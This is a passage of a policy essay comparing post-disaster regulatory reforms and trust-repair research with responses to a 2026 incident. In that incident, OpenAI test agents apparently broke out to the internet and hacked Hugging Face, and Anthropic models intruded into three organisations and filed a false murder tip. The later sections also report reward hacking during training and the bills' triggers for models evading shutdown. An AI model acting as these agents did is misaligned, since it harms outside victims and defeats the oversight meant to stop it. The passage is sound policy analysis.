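Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and a rule largely prevents its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the authority set tougher standards for tsunamis, earthquakes and power failures, and applied them to old plants as well as new ones. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, only 14 had passed the new reviews and restarted by the end of 2025.

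The new authority has been willing to rule against power companies. From 2021 to 2023 it barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security lapses, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. These decisions are good evidence that the authority is independent, but weaker evidence that the plants are safe, since serious accidents are too rare for their number to be a useful measure of safety. The authority still depends on what companies tell it. In January 2026, after a whistleblower had alerted the authority, the owner of the Hamaoka plant admitted that it might have manipulated its earthquake data.

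### Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected roughly $13 billion a year from them and regulated their safety. It had approved a BP spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there. It had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, compared with five for 23 facilities on the Pacific coast, where there was much less oil and much more public opposition.

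Interior Secretary Ken Salazar began to split the service within a month. By October 2011 separate offices handled the revenue, the leases and safety, but all three remained in the Interior Department. A presidential commission had wanted the head of the safety office to serve a fixed term and be protected from political interference. Congress never passed a law to do this, so a later secretary could reverse much of the split by order.

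The commission had also recommended an industry safety institute modelled on INPO. It warned against giving the American Petroleum Institute this role, because it lobbies for oil companies. The Petroleum Institute nonetheless founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. Membership in the center is voluntary.

In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the safety bureau investigated accidents and enforced its rules. The bureau did not issue its main new rule on controlling wells until that year. The Trump administration loosened the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened parts of it again in 2023. A National Academies committee found in 2023 that offshore safety had improved since the spill, but unevenly.

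### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its aircraft certification work to manufacturers' employees. This saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best, but their employer wants a quick approval. A House committee that investigated the crashes found a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing this work reported feeling undue pressure.

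In December 2020, 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, the software involved in both crashes. It also gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees could act on its behalf and made it illegal to pressure them. The law still allowed this delegation because the FAA did not have enough engineers to do without it.

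One provision required aircraft certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, and two versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss the deadline. Congress exempted them that month in return for some smaller safety improvements. The exemption may have been sensible, since it spared pilots from switching between different alert systems in similar aircraft, but a company that expects exemptions has less reason to meet the next deadline.

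The door panel that blew out in January 2024 was only a partial test of the 2020 law, which mainly concerned design. Boeing's workers had made a manufacturing mistake by leaving out the four bolts that held the panel. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and named the FAA's weak inspections as a contributing factor. FAA head Mike Whitaker told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on auditing paperwork. In the three years since the law passed, Boeing's habits had changed much less than its legal duties. A month after the accident, an expert panel created by the law reported that many Boeing employees did not understand how to report safety concerns or feared retaliation if they did.

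The FAA then barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month, a step it had been reluctant to take before. It did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. Because Boeing is paid mainly on delivery, the cap probably mattered more than any fine.

### Conditions for success

Governments usually begin by separating safety regulation from industry promotion. Four cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that this separation is necessary and not enough by itself. The NRC was already separate in 1979, and the split in the Interior Department changed little by itself. Separation can also weaken over time. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside its risks, and to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

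A regulator also needs enough money and expertise to check what companies say. Congress passed a law to reduce the FAA's dependence on Boeing's engineers, but the dependence continued because hiring and training replacements takes many years. For AI this may be the hardest condition to meet, since developers can pay researchers far more than a public agency can.

In the more successful cases, regulators could stop operations and companies believed they would. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and Japan's new nuclear regulator kept reactors shut for years. The FAA became more effective with Boeing when it limited the company's production. The offshore safety bureau can also stop drilling, so being willing to use that power against a large company matters more than having it.

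Nuclear companies were the most exposed to one another's failures, which explains why they policed each other in addition to being regulated. AI developers share this exposure to a lesser degree. A disaster caused by one developer could bring restrictions on all of them, but it could also quickly drive that developer's customers to a competitor. Developers also guard their methods closely, so they would be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers watch them work for two weeks.

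### Birkland and the brief chance for reform

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that policymakers and the public learn about at the same time. Such an event draws attention to a problem and weakens the groups that had kept it off the agenda. The attention soon fades, so people who already have a proposal are best placed to use it. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass an oil pollution law whose main ideas it had debated since the 1970s.

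Birkland's later work is more sceptical about what governments learn. *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) describes the proposals to improve aviation security that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, many of which were still unfinished in September 2001. In a 2009 article, Birkland argued that official reports on lessons learned are often "fantasy documents", a term from the sociologist Lee Clarke. He said their purpose is to show that somebody has done something, and that authorities often publish them too quickly to have worked out what went wrong. BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which listed walruses among the local wildlife, was also a fantasy document.

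Birkland's cases are mostly American, and symbolic change is hard to define in advance. A new agency may look symbolic for years and then prove useful. A practical way to judge a reform soon after a disaster is to ask whether it lets somebody stop a dangerous activity or see evidence they could not see before.

### The response in Congress

The break-in at Hugging Face was a focusing event, although it hurt nobody. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its models were responsible, members of the House introduced two major bills. Both ideas predated OpenAI's statement, as Birkland would expect. The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is time-stamped 13 July, and the audit bill came from a longer draft that its sponsors had released in June.

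| Measure | Who checks the developer | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | National security agencies, if the developer agrees | Only the developer | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Auditors hired by the developer | Only the developer | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security, through incident reports | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
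| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent auditors | Secretary of Commerce | Not yet law; a sponsor has proposed changes |

The Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), the events that could lead to a shutdown order include ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or a model's attempt to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown. The Homeland Security secretary would decide whether to issue the order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

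The bill probably would not have covered the incident that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to systems a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test, and the main model was unreleased.

The bill might not cover the blackout either. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer worth $4 billion, like the one in the earlier example, could easily earn less than $500 million from its grid agent. In that case, even after forty deaths, the department would have no power under this bill to stop the same agent on other networks. A threshold based on what the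 system controls, such as a power grid, would work better than one based on revenue.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the audit bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the core of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page package that also dealt with matters such as workforce training. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill for audits and transparency reports. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), duties increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model above a set amount of computing would have to report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending would also need an independent audit every year. The very largest, perhaps five companies,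 would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model, even one that a developer uses only internally, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the government would have to justify the suspension at a hearing. This power fits the July incident much better than the Kill Switch Act does. But the bill would give it to a department that exists largely to promote American business, which repeats the arrangement Japan abolished in 2012. The bill provides no money, and the commerce secretary would choose the official in charge without a Senate vote.

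Congress could not sensibly pass both bills as they stand, because the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce the only part of the government allowed to restrict a model on these grounds. The sponsors also disagree about state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lieu wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of changes that would move the bill closer to Lieu's position, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text a week later.

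By September, the chance for quick reform seemed to have passed. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described that window as "essentially shut" until after the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted three Senate proposals, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, none of which was advancing.

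The Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass the mildest of the three by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It would have required a kill switch but left control of it, and every decision, to the developers instead of the government. *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill by objecting.

Democrats won both chambers, which may have given reformers a second chance. But any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) also reports that Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, still hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before then.

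### The White House Accord

The administration preferred agreements with the companies. Its executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord that Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

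The Accord at first had no deadlines. A government task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to set some deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, lists them. By 31 December, each company should have formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hired an outside auditor, and announced how it will introduce controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by the same date.

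These are useful steps, and the controls respond directly to what happened in July. But the companies have promised only to hire auditors, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The terms published so far include no penalty for missing a deadline. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

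The companies will also choose and pay the people who check them, and unusually good evidence shows why that matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories. A central fund paid those auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The White House could copy most of this design by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all six companies finance.

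Companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of what to expect from new ones. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House. Based on public disclosures, the companies averaged 52% overall and 17% on protecting models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but the public had no way to know.

The Accord therefore meets few of the conditions that helped elsewhere. The government cannot use it to stop a model. The same administration also promotes the industry, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The best argument for the Accord is that it produced deadlines within ten weeks, while Congress passed nothing.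 It could also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that announced an audit and never held one would risk FTC action.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has not yet had to use that power after a disaster, so nobody knows whether it would act as firmly as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down in 1987.

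### What the companies changed

As described earlier, some companies acted without waiting for the government. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more incidents, and OpenAI let outside researchers test its internal monitoring. These changes were more than symbolic because they gave outsiders new evidence. But each company decided how much to reveal and could stop at any time.

SAFE, a proposed incident exchange, is the closest AI companies have come to a shared institution. But it would not inspect or grade companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind it. By contrast, every American nuclear operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

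An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would need some way to make each developer suffer consequences when another fails. Pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's could do this. A government could also announce that a serious failure at one developer would trigger inspections of every developer running similar models. Companies could inspect one another's safety procedures, such as who can switch off an agent, without revealing how they train their models. They would still need a regulator to whom they could report a member that ignored the inspectors.

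### The case against hasty rules

Rules made after a disaster can do more harm than the danger they address. After Fukushima, Japan's reactors closed one by one, and power from expensive imported fuel replaced their electricity. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that higher prices led people to heat their homes less, causing about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather over four years. By their count, the accident itself killed fewer people. The estimate depends on separating the effect of price from everything else that changed after 2011, but it suggests that shutting something down can also harm people.

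A hospital or bank that relied on an AI model could fail if the government switched the model off without notice. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this worry about business continuity. If a grid operator had no manual fallback, an order to stop its AI agent could cause the blackout the order was meant to prevent. Deployers that run essential services should therefore have to practise working without their AI systems before a regulator gets the power to stop those systems. A shutdown order would also do nothing about an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

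Legislators may also write rules that fit the last incident, when the next will look quite different. The Kemeny Commission, which was critical of the industry, warned that nuclear regulations had become so long and complicated that they could reduce safety, because people concentrated on complying with them. AI changes much faster than reactors do, so a detailed list of required tests could be out of date within a year, and small developers would still have to pay for the tests.

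These are good reasons to be careful about technical standards, but much weaker reasons to delay everything. Before anyone knows exactly what went wrong, governments can preserve evidence, fund a regulator and protect it from the department that promotes the industry. They can also make emergency powers expire quickly, as the FRONTIER Act's 45-day orders would, and make detailed rules lapse unless the regulator renews them.

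Waiting also does harm, because exceptions tend to accumulate when the public isn't paying attention. One of the cheapest reforms after the blackout would be to make the regulator publish every waiver of a safety test, with the name of the official who approved it, the reasons and an expiry date. Had the rule existed earlier, the official might still have waived the test, but the regulator's own engineers, the grid operator's competitors and the local newspapers would have known about the waiver before the blackout.

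## Restoring public trust

The standard definition of trust comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), in which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman describe it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor them. They argue that people trust an organisation if they think it can do the job (ability), cares about their interests (goodwill) and keeps to principles they accept (integrity).

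After the blackout, people could lose trust on each of these grounds. The agent's failure would make them doubt the developer's ability. They would doubt the grid operator's goodwill if it had dropped its manual fallback to save money, and the regulator's integrity if it had kept quiet about the waived test. An apology for a technical mistake would address only the doubt about ability.

People can also rely on an organisation without trusting it. A household cannot choose another grid, so it will keep using electricity from an operator it distrusts.

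### Regaining trust and deserving it

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that societies should aim for organisations to be trustworthy, by which she meant competent, honest and reliable, and for the public to have evidence of which ones are. She thought this a better aim than simply increasing trust, because it is a mistake to trust a dishonest adviser or to refuse to trust an honest one.

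Trust repair is what an organisation does to make others willing to rely on it again after a failure. A good advertising campaign might achieve that without making anything safer. A company can also fix its faults and still not be believed.

O'Neill was also sceptical of transparency for its own sake. Publishing thousands of pages ends secrecy but does not stop deception, and most readers cannot judge what they are given. An organisation does more to earn trust if it gives people information they can check, or agrees to bear some loss if it fails them, as a shop does in a small way when it accepts returns without argument.

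### Apologies and denials

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues tested whether an accused person should apologise or deny the charge. Students watched a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client in a previous job. Some students heard that the accountant had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that the accountant had understated the client's income on purpose, a failure of integrity. In each group, half the students saw the accountant apologise, and the other half saw the accountant deny responsibility.

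The apology worked better for the failure of competence, and the denial worked better for the failure of integrity, probably because people judge the two kinds of failure differently. Even competent people make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage and suggests that the person will learn. But most people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so confessing to cheating confirms that the person is dishonest.

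This is alarming as advice, because a dishonest firm that followed it would lie. But in a second experiment in the same paper, when evidence of guilt came out later, students trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial. A developer that denied hiding a bad test result would therefore be relying on nobody finding it, which is less likely if an independent investigator has the files.

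Companies often prefer to say nothing until they have finished investigating. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), by Donald Ferrin, Kim and two colleagues, reports two experiments in which this worked no better than the less effective of apology and denial. A company that stays silent neither denies guilt nor promises to improve. An honest company may still have to say that it doesn't know yet, but it shouldn't expect much credit for that.

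Lying makes trust much harder to restore. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play several rounds of an investment game. Each player could give money to a partner. The money then tripled, and the partner could share it or keep it all. Trust largely recovered when a partner who had kept everything for a few rounds started sharing. It never fully recovered if the partner had also lied about what they would do, even if the partner later apologised, promised to change and shared every time.

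The experiments involved small sums of money between strangers and no deaths, so they are more useful for comparing responses than for predicting how forty bereaved families would react to an apology.

### Voluntary and forced compensation

Pieter Desmet, David De Cremer and Eric van Dijk used a similar game to study compensation. In *Trust Recovery Following Voluntary or Forced Financial Compensations in the Trust Game* (2011), players who had received an unfair share were compensated, and learned whether their partner had chosen to pay or been forced to. Voluntary payment restored more trust, although how much more depended on how forgiving the player tended to be. Their *In Money We Trust?* (2011) found that paying more than the loss could increase trust further, but not when the partner had clearly acted in bad faith.

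Monitoring seems to follow the same pattern. In *Restoring Trustworthiness after Adverse Events*, Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe (2005) found that people in Japan trusted an organisation more after a failure if it had volunteered for outside monitoring and penalties, but not if somebody else had imposed them.

A voluntary payment is some evidence of a firm's character, while a forced one shows only that the court has power over the firm. This creates a conflict for governments, because compulsory insurance and audits protect people better than voluntary ones but leave a firm fewer ways to show goodwill. O'Neill's distinction suggests that the law should guarantee a minimum, since the families need the money whatever the developer's motives are. A developer that wants to be trusted can still pay sooner or open more of its records than the law requires.

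### Trust in an AI system and its maker

People tend to judge software harshly when it makes mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered people money for accurate forecasts and let them rely on either a statistical model or their own judgement, which was less accurate. In the first experiment, most people who had not seen any forecasts chose the model, but only about a quarter of those who had watched it work and make errors did so. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made larger errors.

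Apologies from machines help only a little. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot picked the wrong box three times, and after each mistake it apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised to do better. By the end, none of these responses had fully restored people's view of the robot.

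People can act very differently in an emergency from how they answer a poll about trust. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half of them had just watched it get lost on the way to a meeting room. People frightened by a blackout might likewise obey an AI system they had told a pollster they would never trust.

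Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi found in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) that consumers judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm had caused harm than when a person had, because an algorithm seemed less responsible for its actions. This difference shrank or disappeared when the algorithm was more like a person, for instance because it learned or held a conversation. An AI agent would be this kind of algorithm, so saying that it acted by itself would do less to reduce the blame on its developer than it would for a less humanlike algorithm.

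One developer's failure may also reduce trust in the others. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung told people about a mistake in a public service, such as a wrong decision about disability benefits. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) reports that people were more likely to expect a different algorithm elsewhere to fail after an algorithm's mistake than to expect another official to fail after an official's mistake. They thought of algorithms as much alike. This belief has some basis, since many deployers now rent the same few models.

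### Repair in stages

Organisations have more options than an accountant in a video. Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz set out a sequence of four stages in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009):

1. In the first days, the organisation acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and deals with any cause it already knows about.
2. It then diagnoses what went wrong, covering its structure and culture as well as the people directly involved.
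3. It apologises and makes amends for what the diagnosis found, and reforms whatever failed.
4. Finally, it checks whether the reforms have worked.

To repair trust, an organisation has to restrain the behaviour that caused the distrust, for example with new rules or dismissals, and give positive evidence of its ability, goodwill and integrity. Gillespie and Dietz thought that doing only one of these would fail. They also stressed that the organisation must diagnose what went wrong before making its main reforms, because a firm that announces a remedy too early may fix the wrong thing.

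The 2009 paper was theoretical and mostly concerned employees' trust in their own employer. *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (2014), by Gillespie, Dietz and Steve Lockey, applied its ideas to a British utility company that had been through a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. The study supported most of the recommended steps, including an open investigation, an accurate explanation, apologies, penalties and reform of the whole system. Apology helped here, although Kim's experiments suggest that it backfires after dishonesty. The company could hardly have denied the charge, and it did much more than apologise.

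German police raided the engineering company Siemens in 2006 over bribes it had paid around the world. Siemens replaced its top managers, hired outside lawyers to investigate, offered an amnesty to employees who came forward and greatly tightened its rules. Peter Eberl, Daniel Geiger and Michael Aßländer reported in *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* (2015) that the strict rules reassured outsiders but annoyed employees, who found them cumbersome and felt distrusted. An AI developer has particular reason to worry about such a reaction from employees, because its researchers can easily find work elsewhere and are often the first to notice a danger.

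Both are studies of single companies that survived, so they cannot show how often the steps work.

### Nuclear power and public opinion

Opinion polls cover much longer periods than experiments do. In Japan, the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper has regularly asked whether the country should restart its nuclear reactors. Opponents outnumbered supporters for more than a decade after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and still led by 47% to 38% in February 2022. A year later, supporters led by 51% to 42%.

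Japan had reformed its nuclear regulation by 2013, about ten years before a majority supported restarting the reactors. Opposition had been softening for a few years, which suggests that time played a part. But opinion shifted most sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fuel prices and Japan went through a winter of expensive electricity.

People could accept nuclear power and still distrust the company that had failed. TEPCO owns both the Fukushima plant and the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata prefecture. In a survey the prefecture published in autumn 2025, about 60% of residents said the conditions for restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had not been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running it. The governor still approved the restart that November.

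American opinion followed a similar course. In CBS News polls, approval for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and to 34% after Chernobyl in 1986. Three Mile Island caused only part of this decline. Even so, support was low while American reactors were becoming much safer.

Gallup has asked since 1994 whether people favour nuclear energy as a source of electricity. Support reached 62% in 2010 and fell to 44% in 2016, although no American plant had a serious accident in between. Gallup attributed the low figure to cheap petrol, which had left people less worried about energy. By 2025, with demand for electricity rising, support was back to 61%.

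In both countries, then, need explains the timing of the recovery better than reform does, since most people notice their electricity bills more than improvements in reactor inspections. Reform may still have been necessary. If Japan had kept its old regulator, rising fuel prices might not have been enough, and a second accident would surely have undone any recovery.

### Passengers and the 737 MAX

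Passengers returned to the Boeing 737 MAX more quickly than they had said they would. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the aircraft resumed American service in December 2020, respondents were told about its safety problems. More than half said they would be unlikely to fly on it, and 45% said they would still be unlikely to do so after it had been back for six months. Airlines had little trouble filling it once it was back on their schedules.

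Continued bookings after a crash are weak evidence of trust, because many passengers don't know which aircraft they have booked, and changing flights costs money. Those who can easily choose do react for a while. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used travel-agent bookings to estimate the effect of a 1989 DC-10 crash in Iowa. It found that about a third of the travellers who would otherwise have taken a DC-10 initially avoided it, and that most of this effect was gone within two months. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the travel site Kayak reported that its filter for excluding the aircraft was used about fifteen times as much as before. American airports still screened a record number of passengers that year.

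Passengers returned to the DC-10 within two months, which is too short for a manufacturer to reform anything, so they must have come back because time had passed or because the flights were convenient. Likewise, a hospital or bank that has built its work around an AI model will probably keep using it after a disaster, and its customers will seldom know which model it uses. A government could therefore learn very little from continued sales about whether the developer deserved trust.

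### Surveys of trust in AI

AI companies had little public trust to lose. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Americans were becoming more wary before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier.

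Polls that asked the same question before and after July come closest to measuring its effect. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. However, 73% were now at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

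Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which used a different survey design, also found no overall change since late 2024, with 46% confident that AI would act in the public interest. The interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August, so many people answered before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The sample also came from an online panel that was not randomly chosen. Although the average held steady, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, which looks more like a response to politics than to anything a developer did.

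The public did come to see AI as a more important issue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August and 21% in early October. Two-thirds wanted more regulation, up six points since December. This continued a slight earlier trend. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who thought government had done too little rose from 65% to 68% between early spring and mid-July, though that change could be due to chance.

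General opinion of AI may even have recovered by the autumn. A second report from the same organisation, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% in September to 46% in the first days of October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. The second poll began two days after the AI companies signed the White House Accord, but one month's change is too little evidence to credit the Accord. Neither figure measures trust in any company.

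A near miss seems to have made people want more control over AI without changing how far they trusted it. A disaster would test that trust much more severely. The Three Mile Island accident killed no one immediately, but it frightened people into leaving their homes and had a large effect on public opinion.

### How the 2026 disclosures were received

No poll measured what people thought of the companies' own accounts of their failures. The reactions on record come from journalists, researchers, politicians and the police, who read such accounts far more closely than the public does.

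OpenAI's announcement of 21 July gave only an outline. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that within three days Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was asking for far more detail, and John Schulman, a co-founder, wanted a transcript. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still investigating. This was probably true, but it was poorly received, as Ferrin's experiments would predict.

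The following week, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the two in its headline. Hugging Face gave exact dates and described how the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. It also corrected its account, whose first version seemed to say that the agents had hacked another company's infrastructure.

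The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face was the victim, so it had less to lose by being candid, and OpenAI had helped with Hugging Face's report. The seven points also named the software that the agents had exploited to reach the internet, which Hugging Face had not done.

OpenAI published its full 37-page report on 26 August. In it, the company admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on those signals. On 27 June a security tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents, and the on-call staff had decided the test could continue. OpenAI also conceded that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment.

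These were damaging admissions, and OpenAI deserves credit for them. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents and was almost all text, whereas Hugging Face had published code and other evidence from its systems. O'Neill would say that this made OpenAI's report harder to check. An outside engineer can test code but has to take a narrative on trust.

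The missed warnings also made it less clear what kind of failure this was. Staff may not have understood them, which would be a failure of ability. But if staff understood them and carried on because stopping was inconvenient, the failure was closer to one of goodwill or integrity, and an apology for a technical mistake would not be enough. Only internal records could show which it was.

Representative Greg Casar had asked for such records on 10 August. OpenAI replied three weeks later, referring him to its published report, a conference talk and the outside researchers' review, but did not include the logs. In a response his office published on 2 September, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and said that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was not the same as public release. The questions he listed as unanswered included how often OpenAI's models had reached the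 internet without permission and whether monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests.

OpenAI may have had decent reasons to hold back the raw logs, which could show others how to repeat the attack. But it could have answered a question about numbers without that risk. In a similar letter to Anthropic, Casar asked what rules the company had for notifying the government and the people affected by an incident.

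Anthropic had begun well. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions by its models into other organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Nobody had accused it of anything, so the disclosure was the kind of voluntary act that earned trust in the experiments.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police had a worse reception. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models, told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, filled in a form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. The police system treated the message as spam, so detectives never saw it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the department calling the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and reminding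 technology companies that such cases involve grieving families. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, so the episode cast more doubt on the company's ability than on its honesty.

### Trust in developers, deployers and regulators

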